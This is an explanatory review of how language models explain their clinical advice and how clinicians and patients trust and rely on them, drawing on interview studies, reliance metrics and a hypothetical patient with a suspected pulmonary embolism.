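# Interpretability and trust requirements for language models in clinical decision support

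## Language models in clinical decisions and what counts as an explanation

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or a patient information or recommendations about a particular patient's diagnosis or care. Most of it is routine, such as a warning in the hospital record that two drugs interact, or a calculator that estimates the risk of heart attack from age, blood pressure and cholesterol. Since late 2022 it has also included large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to a prompt. Some also read images. A doctor can describe a case in ordinary English and get back a diagnosis, a drug and a dose, usually with reasons.

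Whether anyone should act on a language model's answer depends partly on the reasons behind it. But people use "explanation" for anything from a percentage to a page of argument, and only some of these have much to do with how the model reached its answer.

### An old demand

Doctors wanted reasons from computers long before LLMs. MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford in the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for serious infections. It held several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. When the program prompted the doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. For example, a rule might treat the fact that the patient caught the infection in hospital, together with two other facts, as evidence for a particular organism. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal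 that the rule served. After MYCIN gave its advice, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it.

The rules on the screen were the rules the program had run, so the explanation matched the computation, but it could still omit the reasons behind the rules. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, pointed out in 1983 that it had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children but no record of the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

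Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems*, asked physicians what they would require of such programs. The physicians ranked the ability to explain advice first and never making a wrong diagnosis near the bottom. Few of them had used such a program, but their answers suggest that physicians would accept one that sometimes erred if they could see the reasons for its advice. MYCIN never went into routine use, even though outside specialists rated its treatment choices for meningitis about as highly as those of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty.

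### Present use

Forty-five years later, American clinicians have a consultation program on their phones. The largest count comes from a study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers medical questions with citations to the literature, which Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Of the queries, 51.9 percent concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment; diagnosis made up 13.9 percent. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the sample included 952,008 verified clinicians, of whom 556,200 were physicians. It also reports that, depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 percent of questions fell outside the clinician's own field, where clinicians are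 least able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The share was highest in emergency medicine.

The study measured use, not whether the answers were right or whether patients did better. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary, points out that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the *JAMA* journals license content to the platform. It also notes that published evaluations of these tools mostly concern diagnosis and exam questions, while physicians mostly ask about treatment.

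The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) polled 1,692 US physicians in January and February. Its headline figure of 81 percent combines the 72 percent who had at least one AI application in their practice with the 9 percent who were unsure which ones their practice offered. Many of those applications write notes or find billing codes, but 39 percent of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13 percent in 2024, and 17 percent used it to help with diagnosis. Clinicians use both general-purpose and medical chatbots, and Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* reports a lack of independent evaluation of whether either kind improves patients' health.

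### One patient, seven displays

Ruth, an invented patient, is 61. Nine days after a gallbladder operation, she arrives in an emergency department short of breath, with a sharp pain on the right side when she breathes in. She has no fever. Her heart rate is 112, her blood oxygen is 91 percent, and her left calf is swollen and sore. A chest X-ray shows a pale patch at the base of the right lung. The doctor suspects either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, a clot that has travelled to the lung, and asks a language model about the case.

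At a minimum, the screen shows an answer with no explanation, such as "pulmonary embolism". The doctor can only compare it with her own opinion.

A confidence figure such as "87 percent" gives her a reason to take the answer more or less seriously, provided the system is calibrated, meaning that about 87 in 100 of the answers given that figure should be correct. With an LLM, the number contains no information about Ruth, whether it comes from the probabilities the model assigns to possible words or is just text the model writes when asked how sure it is.

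A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output. One way to make one is to cover each region of the X-ray in turn and record how far the model's score for the diagnosis falls. On Ruth's X-ray, the pale patch is red. This confirms that the model's output depended on the patch and not on, say, a label in the corner. It does not help the doctor choose, because pneumonia and lung tissue that has died beyond a clot can both cause a pale patch.

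A feature ranking scores how much each fact about a patient contributed to a prediction, as the heat map does for pixels. Shapley values are a common way to compute these scores. Suppose a risk model puts the chance of a clot at 10 percent with no information about the patient, at 30 percent given the recent operation alone, at 20 percent given the fast heart rate alone, and at 60 percent given both. The operation adds 20 points if it enters first and 40 if it enters after the heart rate, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. The heart rate adds 10 or 30, so its value is 20. The two values sum to the full rise from 10 to 60 percent. With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could enter, and the amount of computation grows quickly. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, argue that saliency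 maps (heat maps of this sort) and attribution methods carry over poorly to LLMs, which are far more complex and can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

A differential diagnosis is a ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Ruth's might rank embolism first, then pneumonia, then heart failure, with the findings for and against each. Doctors already reason this way. But the list describes Ruth's condition, and a reader learns little from it about the model.

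A chain-of-thought explanation is step-by-step reasoning that the model writes out with its answer. For example, a model might reason that surgery raises the risk of clots, a swollen calf suggests one in the leg, a fast heart rate and low oxygen are consistent with the clot having moved to the lung, and the absence of fever counts against pneumonia. A doctor can check each step against her medical knowledge, but this does not show whether the steps produced the answer. Mesinovic and colleagues also caution that such explanations often lack factual grounding and are open to bias.

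The last kind of explanation is a cited source. In retrieval-augmented generation, the technique behind most source-linked answers, the system searches a collection of documents and the model writes its answer from the relevant passages. Suppose the answer recommends a D-dimer test, a blood test for fragments of broken-down clots, and cites a guideline passage saying that a negative result rules out embolism. The passage exists and is about the right disease. But under the guidelines, a negative D-dimer rules out embolism only in patients whose likelihood of a clot is low or moderate. Ruth's is high, so she should go straight to a scan. A doctor would discover the restriction only by opening the link. Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites NBC interviews in which most doctors said they opened the links only after an unexpected result.

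There is no general answer to which of these is best, and little agreement on how to find one. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 studies in which people used AI explanations in health care. They argue that an explanation's success also depends on the user, the setting and the model, and they found no consensus on what to measure.

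### Good reasons and real reasons

An explanation is whatever a user sees as the reason for a model's output, whether or not it is the true cause. Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out how the model reached that output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the true cause of the output.

Suppose Ruth's X-ray came from a portable bedside machine, which hospitals tend to use for their sickest patients. Suppose also that such images went with grave diagnoses in the model's training data, and that this association tipped the output towards embolism. The written reasoning about calves and surgery would then be medically sound but unfaithful. A faithful explanation would mention the portable machine, and any doctor who read it would discount the answer, even though it happens to be right in this case.

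MYCIN's explanations were automatically faithful because it could print the rules it had used. An LLM computes its output by arithmetic on billions of learned numbers and has no such rules to print, so an explanation has to be either more output from the same model or the result of another method that researchers apply to it.

Not all writers in this field use the words this way. Mesinovic and colleagues treat trust as something an AI has when it meets certain confidence measures. They also give an example of a faithfulness metric, which checks whether a model's reasons for choosing a blood-pressure drug agree with guidelines such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. This check is worth making, but it measures whether the reasons are medically sound, so the unfaithful account of Ruth's case would pass.

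### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's stated willingness to depend on a system, whether or not the system deserves it, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user depends on the system in practice. Trust and reliance can easily differ. For example, a junior doctor alone at night may distrust a program but follow its advice because there is no one else to ask. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and concluded that trust ratings are a poor guide to whether people follow the right advice.

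Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance, also called automation bias, is following advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.

To measure these, an experimenter has each person answer alone, then shows the model's advice, then lets the person answer again. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios in 2023, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out as counts of cases. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the model right:

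$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first wrong and the model right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the model wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where the person kept the right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was first right and the model wrong}}$$

Ideally both would be 100 percent. Two hypothetical doctors, Amin and Berg, each judge the same 100 cases. Working alone, they get the same 70 right, and the model gets 80 right.

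| Doctor's first answer | Model's answer | Cases | Amin right at the end | Berg right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All cases | | 100 | 79 | 79 |

Amin's relative AI reliance is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, and Berg's is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. Amin's relative self-reliance is 3 out of 10, and Berg's is 9 out of 10. Both doctors improve from 70 to 79, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them, but Amin gave up seven correct answers because of the model and Berg gave up one. A third doctor who always copied the model would have a relative self-reliance of zero but would score 80, higher than either of them.

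How the errors arose matters even though they total 21 for each doctor. Seven of Amin's patients would have got the right diagnosis if Amin had never opened the program. Amin's score also depends heavily on the model staying good. At a clinic with less familiar cases, each doctor might still get 70 right alone while the model gets only 60. Suppose the doctor and the model are both right in 40 cases, only the model is right in 20, only the doctor in 30, and neither in 10. If the doctors' habits stay the same, Berg gets 40 + 10 + 27 = 77 right. Amin gets 40 + 16 + 9 = 65, fewer than the 70 Amin would get alone.

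A milder version of this appears in real data. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, first on their own and then with an LLM's answer and its sources. Average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were right at first and the LLM was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6 percent of the time (their "relative self-reliance").

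That last figure rests on 48 decisions out of 736. Small samples are inherent in this measure because a good model is seldom wrong on a question that the doctor got right, so the number most relevant to safety has the smallest sample. Both ratios also ignore every case in which the doctor and the model agree from the start. If both say pneumonia and Ruth has a clot, the model's agreement may well stop the doctor from looking further. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scoring method that counts such a case as overreliance, but it cannot distinguish a doctor whom the model misled from one who had already made the same mistake.

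They also found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices rather than people with expertise in the task. Both ratios require an answer given before the advice appears, so neither can be calculated for a doctor who types in the symptoms before forming an opinion.

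## What clinicians say they need

Most research on what clinicians want from an AI system consists of interviews with a dozen or so people. Few of the interviews are about language models. Most are about a program that predicts one thing from a patient's record, such as the risk of sudden deterioration, so applying the answers to a chatbot takes some care.

### Guidance and metrics

Between August and November 2024, Simone Mingels, a researcher at Maastricht, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for 30 to 60 minutes each. The clinicians described the information they would ideally receive about an AI system, and the experts described what they thought clinicians should receive. Both groups also discussed three existing formats for documenting a model, including the Model Card, a short document in which developers describe a model's purpose, test results and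 limits.

Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) cared less about technical transparency than about whether an output was relevant and how to act on it in their normal work. The AI experts in the study concentrated on technical characteristics and performance metrics. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalyses the same interviews.

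Suppose a program puts Ruth's chance of a clot at 60 percent. An expert of this kind would tell her doctor how well the program separated patients with clots from patients without them in a test set. But the doctor wants to know whether 60 percent is high enough to start a blood thinner before the scan. A sensible threshold depends on how often the program is wrong and in which direction, but a doctor in an emergency department has no time to work out the threshold from the test results.

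The clinicians in these interviews largely let their institutions decide which systems to trust. They also reported having little legal or organisational support when an output was uncertain or wrong. A sample of sixteen people is too small to show how common these views are, but people like the experts write the documentation that hospitals receive, so the mismatch is likely to occur in practice.

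Staff in other settings also want something they can act on. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested a prototype with 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina, four of them physicians. The screen showed a patient's risk of viral failure, meaning that treatment no longer keeps the virus under control, and the factors behind that risk. The staff interpreted the prediction using indicators they already relied on, and they considered a patient's social circumstances central to the risk. They said their trust would be conditional and would grow over time. The risk levels on the screen were placeholders, so the staff were giving opinions about a design, not a working model.

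In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), twelve clinicians thought aloud as they used a language model to work through complex written cases in 90-minute online sessions. On their own, they used the model to look things up, typing simple prompts and scanning the reply for one detail that confirmed their view before moving on. In a second phase, five of the clinicians wrote a referral note to a specialist and used it as the prompt, and they engaged more deeply with the model's reasoning. The clinicians disliked probabilistic language and screens with several layers, and they preferred a visual layout of the reasoning to paragraphs of text. Long written arguments from a chatbot therefore suit these clinicians poorly, even when the reasoning is good.

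### Explanations at first and later

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units, mainly about software that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger the hospital's early warning system. The clinicians wanted explanations for complicated patients and unfamiliar situations, and thought junior staff needed them most. Many saw little need for an explanation for a routine blood test or the choice of a bed.

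Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and matter less once they have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but the participants were predicting what they would need. Eleven of the 14 had used decision support without AI, and the other three worked with paper charts.

The researchers also presented two patients for whom the alert had been right. For each patient, two methods listed the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction, and the lists differed. For the first patient, one method's list began with the vital sign that had triggered the alert, and the other method left it out. The clinicians were mostly unconcerned because they would examine the patient either way. Six of them said that an accurate prediction earns more trust than an accurate explanation.

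But every alert in the exercise was correct. On a real ward, nobody knows whether an alert is correct when it goes off, and an explanation that fits the patient badly may be an early sign of a false alarm. The clinicians could also be relaxed because the response to a deterioration alert is to go and look at the patient, which takes little effort and does no harm. Following advice about a drug can do harm. One senior doctor in the study would trust such a system to list the patients to see first, but not to choose drugs or doses.

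Twelve of the 14 participants said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their understanding of the patient. Agreement is a reasonable check on a tool that makes strange mistakes, but it gives little protection against mistakes the clinician would also make. Relying on it also leads clinicians to discount the tool when its output includes something they missed. Four participants, however, said a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

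Other surveys also put performance ahead of explanation. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. The professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as influences on trust, but they consistently asked for explanations too. In *Is accuracy enough?*, staff and patients in clinical neurophysiology, the specialty that records electrical activity in the brain and nerves, said their trust depended on documented performance, representative training data and agreement with clinicians. They also wanted to understand how the system reached its conclusions. Some staff trusted AI systems less in general because they had worked with ones that performed badly.

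*Perceptions of health care perceptions regarding trust in medical artificial intelligence*, a Spanish survey built around four clinical scenarios, found that professionals who were more familiar with AI trusted it more, and that younger participants and physicians accepted it more readily than other groups. Most respondents reported low or moderate familiarity. The survey cannot show whether familiarity increases trust or whether people who already trust AI are more likely to try it. It also measured how much respondents trust AI, not how much they rely on it.

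### Feature scores and clinical reasons

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used way of explaining predictions from patient data. It estimates the Shapley values described earlier, usually shown as a bar chart with longer bars for the features that moved the prediction further. In *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation*, the researchers chose SHAP because clinicians had said that a list of the most influential features was critical. The list allowed them to compare the model's process with their own judgement.

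*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing the system's advice, which was a result alone, a result with SHAP scores, or a result with a clinical explanation. There were six cases for each format. In an invented example, a SHAP chart might give low haemoglobin a score of +0.8 and the type of operation +0.5. A clinical explanation might be that the patient's haemoglobin is already 8.1 and this operation usually causes substantial blood loss, so two units should be ready.

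The doctors accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical explanation, and acceptance went with higher ratings for trust, satisfaction and usability. Acceptance here means moving towards the system's advice, which is good only when the advice is right. A well-written reason for a wrong recommendation could raise acceptance just as much. In the terms used earlier, a higher acceptance rate could mean more relative AI reliance, less relative self-reliance, or both.

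In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals found the bars and colours of SHAP charts quick to read, although one said they did not know what a SHAP value was and others found the units unclear until someone explained them. They asked for normal ranges alongside the scores. Many approved of the chart because it agreed with their clinical experience. One was pleased to see NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, at the top, where cardiologists would expect it.

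*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation in a survey of 32 American clinicians, 25 of them nurses and only three doctors. The explanations were for a model that read intensive-care admission notes and predicted whether the patient would die in hospital. Fifteen participants preferred a rationale written by a language model, giving the main reasons for and against the prediction. Twelve preferred LIME, a method that alters or removes words in the note and highlights those that affect the prediction most. Nobody ranked highlights based on the model's attention weights first, partly because they marked words like "of" and "with". No participant rated the written rationales as unreasonable or hard to understand.

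GPT-4 wrote these popular rationales after receiving the admission note, the predicted outcome and six worked examples from other patients. It had no access to the inner workings of the separate model that made the prediction, so it could only produce good medical reasons for a given answer. The attention highlights, which came directly from the prediction model, were the least popular. Attention weights are not necessarily a faithful account of a model either, but the result suggests that clinicians judge an explanation by whether it makes medical sense, which is the part they can check. Hou and Wang removed examples with obvious errors before the survey, so it could not show how the clinicians would respond to a bad rationale.

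### Legal reasons

Doctors also want explanations because they may have to defend a decision later. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians, from second-year residents to experienced clinicians, for about an hour each. The physicians imagined choosing a drug dose using a mock patient record that included an AI recommendation and an explanation. The interviewers asked what mistakes the computer and its users might make, and avoided raising legal risk themselves.

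All ten physicians worried about relying on the system without thinking, which could amount to negligence in a malpractice claim. One imagined a computer diagnosing a patient's chest pain as reflux, and a doctor treating the reflux and missing a heart attack.

Some clinicians also worried about documentation. One physician said that following institutional guidelines protects a doctor from liability, and that a recorded conversation with the patient's specialist makes prescribing more comfortable. It is unclear whether a recorded exchange with an AI would protect a doctor in the same way. Another physician wondered what would happen in a lawsuit if the record showed that a doctor had rejected the AI's advice because it didn't match guidelines. A lawyer could ask which guidelines, and how well the doctor knew them. An explanation would help here if it named the guideline behind the recommendation,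 which a list of feature scores does not do.

Nine of the ten clinicians said they would read the patient summary first, then check their thinking with a medical algorithm, and look at the AI's recommendation last. This order protects their independent judgement. However, most also described disregarding the AI if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. A doctor who always did this would have a relative AI reliance of zero, and the system could reassure them but never correct their mistakes.

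Mansi and Riedl note that physicians act on the legal risk they perceive, which earlier research has found to be inaccurate. Better explanations may therefore do little for a doctor who misunderstands the law, and the rules also differ between countries. Concern about liability appears in more than one legal system. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, based on 22 interviews, physicians tended to discuss AI in terms of diagnostic responsibility and liability, while pharmacists spoke more about doses and drug interactions. Participants were reluctant to rely on AI without clear governance, documentation procedures and legal responsibility. They also wanted evidence that a tool had worked locally.

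### Overall accuracy and similar patients

Clinicians put a lot of weight on accuracy, but several findings suggest that showing them an accuracy figure is not enough.

Benchmark scores are a poor summary of how capable physicians perceive a language model to be. In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 37 physicians score and rank analyses of nine clinical cases, some written by language models and some by doctors. Models that did better on standard medical benchmarks also seemed more capable to the physicians, but each further gain on the benchmark added less to that impression. The extra points may measure something of little clinical value, or physicians may be unable to tell two strong models apart.

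Performance figures can also lower trust. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians gave an average trust rating of 4.95 to a display with the Centor score, a familiar strep throat checklist. Trust averaged 4.65 for a display of the system's performance characteristics and 4.62 for one showing each feature's contribution. A display with examples of other cases averaged 4.82, not significantly different from the checklist. Lower trust may be appropriate if clinicians learned from the figures that the system was less reliable than they had assumed.

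A more basic problem is that an average hides differences between groups of patients. Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 breathless patients, or 80 percent. It is right about only 44 of the 100 who had recent surgery, compared with 756 of the other 900. For Ruth, nine days after an operation, the relevant figure is 44 percent, and a doctor who knew only the 80 percent figure would rely on the model far too much. *One Size Fits None* (2025) documents real medical models that performed worse for some groups, such as older patients, certain ethnic groups and patients with poorer data. The proposed remedy is a document like the leaflet in a box of medicine, with performance figures for each subgroup.

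*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) recommends showing physicians how the system did on similar past cases. It cites a controlled study of 272 participants in which showing the system's record on similar cases improved decisions, but stating its overall accuracy did not. The study is almost certainly the one in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney et al., 2025), which had the same number of participants and the same five conditions, and whose four authors all worked on the later article. The participants in that study were American adults from Prolific, an online pool of paid volunteers, rather than a sample of clinicians. They guessed whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, a task Behzad and colleagues chose partly because, unlike medical diagnosis, it requires no expertise.

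Each participant judged 40 people. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's prediction, either by itself, with a statement that the AI was 80 percent accurate, with its confidence in that prediction, or with its accuracy for similar individuals. For the last figure, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to sort cases by where the first tended to go wrong, then reported the first model's accuracy in each category. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The confidence and similar-case figures were below 80 percent in half of those eight, which gave some warning, and above 80 percent in the other half, which was misleading.

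The two accounts of the results conflict. Behzad and colleagues reported that any level of information about performance improved decisions compared with no feedback, and that the similar-case figure was only slightly better than the confidence figure at helping people decide when to trust the AI. Wang and colleagues report that overall accuracy did not help and that the similar-case record was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The last claim is surprising because the researchers had picked cases in which both figures fell on the same side of 80 percent. The similar-case figure may have been less extreme than the confidence figure. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which doctors seldom do. The study justifies testing similar-case records with clinicians, but it does not establish that they work in medicine.

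Such records are also hard to produce. If a hospital had seen only 20 patients like Ruth and the model had been right about nine of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 68 percent. Also matching on her age and X-ray would make the group more like her but even smaller. For a chatbot, someone would also have to collect past questions with their correct answers, but the company that runs it usually never finds out what happened to the patient.

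One display in Hou and Wang's survey retrieved the three most similar patients from the training data, but only from those whose outcome matched the prediction. Such a display supports every prediction, right or wrong, and doesn't show how well the model performed on similar patients. Participants often said it helped them trust the model, although it was their least preferred option for real clinical use.

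### A list of stated needs

Clinicians in these studies expressed nine needs. The order is not a ranking.

1. Evidence that the system is accurate for patients and hospitals like their own.
2. A sign of how far to rely on this particular answer, such as its certainty or a warning about possible bias. Some clinicians want percentages and others dislike probabilistic language.
3. Reasons in clinical terms, which they can compare with their own judgement.
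4. An understanding of how the system actually reached its conclusion. Clinicians raise this less often than need 3, and seldom distinguish the two.
5. Guidance on what to do with the output.
6. Attention to the whole patient, including trends over time, medical history and social circumstances.
7. A short display that they can take in at a glance, with more detail for those who want it.
8. A connection to guidelines and references that they already trust.
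9. Clear rules on what to record when they accept or reject the advice, and on who is responsible if it turns out badly.

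## What patients say they need

In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. In a citizens' jury, a cross-section of the public hears evidence, questions expert witnesses and then votes. Clinicians in interviews tend to ask for both accuracy and reasons, but the jurors had to give up some of one to get more of the other.

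### Accuracy against explanation

Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) report in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* that the organisers picked the 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match the public's views on automation. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 were uncomfortable with the idea of handing more decisions entirely to machines as the machines improved.

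The jurors considered four uses of AI. Two were medical: diagnosing a stroke and matching a donated kidney to a patient. The others were shortlisting job applicants and judging whether an offender was likely to reoffend. For each use, they chose between three systems. The first followed rules, as MYCIN did, so anyone could trace all its reasoning, but it was less accurate than a human expert. The second was as accurate as the expert, and people could find out which facts affected its output but not how. The third was a deep learning system that was more accurate than the expert but gave almost no explanation.

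| Use | Chose full explanation, below expert accuracy | Chose partial explanation, expert accuracy | Chose almost no explanation, above expert accuracy | Thought an explanation at least fairly important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 | 10 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 | 13 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 | 24 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 | 26 |

In the kidney case, 13 jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three voted for a system that offered one. People may want an explanation but be unwilling to accept lower accuracy to get it. Van der Veer and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier survey in which 88 percent of 170 physicians, who were not asked to accept more errors in return, preferred explainable AI.

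The jurors seem to have valued an explanation mainly when the person affected could act on it. In the stroke case, they argued that treatment depends on getting the diagnosis right, and that doctors don't usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke anyway. One juror compared the kidney patient to a lottery winner, who needs to know about the win but not the order in which the balls came up. The jurors thought an explanation would be more useful to a rejected job applicant, who could improve before applying again. The few who voted for partial explanations in the medical cases argued similarly that patients might learn how to avoid a second stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney.

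Some jurors had doubts about the opaque system even in medicine. They worried that doctors would rely on it and lose their skills. One pointed out that kidney transplant data come from people who were well enough to receive a transplant, so a system might underrate sicker patients who would still benefit. The medical cases were the only ones in which jurors asked who would be responsible for a wrong decision.

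The votes are an imperfect comparison between medicine and the other fields because the witnesses differed. Those in the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. Those in the other cases were recruiters and criminal justice experts, who use such systems but are not subject to them. The kidney patient probably made accuracy seem urgent.

The choice between an accurate answer and an explained one also fits chatbots poorly. An LLM will write an explanation for any answer, so patients rarely have to choose, but the explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Deciding to do without an explanation, as the jurors did, is different from accepting a false one. The jurors also knew how accurate each system was, because the organisers had fixed the figures, while a patient using a chatbot has no such figure for cases like their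 own.

### Three things to explain

Suppose a scan confirms Ruth's clot and she goes home with a blood thinner. The explanation she wants may be about her illness (why she got a clot and how long she has to take the tablets), the model (why it ranked embolism above pneumonia) or responsibility (who made the decision and whom to call if it was wrong).

Most of what patients ask a doctor to explain is of the first kind. *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, a 2025 experiment, divides the explanation of a diagnosis into four parts: the symptoms that confirm the condition, the reasons for choosing it over other possible diagnoses, the treatment options with a recommendation, and how well the medicine works. None of these requires knowing how a model works, and in Ruth's case a doctor who had never opened the program could explain all four.

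LLMs are good at this kind of explanation. In *Validation of an AI-powered mobile application for personalizing medical note explanations*, 54 people compared medical notes with versions that an AI had rewritten for a particular reader, such as a teenager with migraine. They preferred the rewritten version in 189 of 270 comparisons and answered 98 percent of factual questions about the content correctly. But the contents of those notes were already settled. When a chatbot also makes the diagnosis, it can explain a wrong one just as clearly, and a patient may take that clarity as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

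Explanations of the model suit patients less well than they suit doctors. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. Given a list of feature scores, for example, a doctor can at least check whether the top features make medical sense. A patient could read that her heart rate added 20 points to her risk, but she has no way to judge whether 20 is reasonable.

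Telling patients who is responsible for their care does not require a technical explanation. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that patients should know who or what exercised authority over their care, even if no one can explain the algorithm. The juries' concern about accountability is consistent with this view. Their verdicts contributed to guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The project's interim report (ICO and The Turing, 2019) recommended that organisations take a standard approach to internal accountability, to help settle who is responsible for a system that explains its decisions.

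### Causes, mechanisms and alternatives

A study from November 2026 asked physicians and patient proxies, people who stand in for patients, about different kinds of explanation in clinical scenarios. Three of the kinds are easiest to tell apart in Ruth's case:

- A causal explanation names what brought something about: "The operation and the days in bed caused a clot to form in your leg."
- A mechanistic explanation describes how the process works: "The clot blocks blood from reaching part of the lung, so that part can't pass oxygen into your blood."
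- A counterfactual explanation names what would have to be different for the answer to change: "If your calf were not swollen and you had not had surgery, pneumonia would be more likely."

*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that both groups valued causal and mechanistic explanations, but the patient proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. This fits the juries' views, since a rejected job applicant could use a counterfactual explanation. Counterfactuals also address a patient's natural worry that the doctor or the program missed something that would have changed the diagnosis.

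*The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a 2021 experiment on symptom-checker apps, gives some reasons why counterfactuals might suit lay people. Children begin to think counterfactually at around the age of two, and people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. But the paper's example, in which an AI explains that it would not have found a tumour if certain pixels in a mammogram had not been white, is of little use to a patient. A counterfactual needs to change something the patient understands, such as a symptom or a test result.

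Counterfactuals can be about the illness or about the model, and the two can differ. If Ruth's calf were normal, pneumonia might be the better diagnosis, but the model would still answer embolism because of the portable X-ray machine. With a chatbot, anyone can test the claim about the model by deleting the swollen calf from the question and asking again, preferably several times. Few patients are likely to think of doing this, and a patient's satisfaction with a counterfactual is not evidence that it would pass the test.

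### A doctor who decides first

The jurors judged systems that made the decision, but more often AI supports a doctor who makes it, and the patient sees only the doctor. Schaffernak (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, studied how the details of that support affect what patients think. In two online experiments, members of the German public imagined being the patient in four visits to an eye doctor: a screening for diabetic eye disease, an emergency with a detached retina, a check for future health risks and a glaucoma follow-up.

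The first experiment divided 489 participants into three groups. In the first group, the doctor worked without AI. In the second, the AI highlighted features in the images of the eye, which Schaffernak calls descriptive support. In the third, it also suggested a preliminary diagnosis. The doctor always made the final decision. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the decision averaged 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Participants in the third group were also more likely to feel that the doctor would overlook their particular circumstances. But the kind of support made no significant difference to whether participants would follow the advice.

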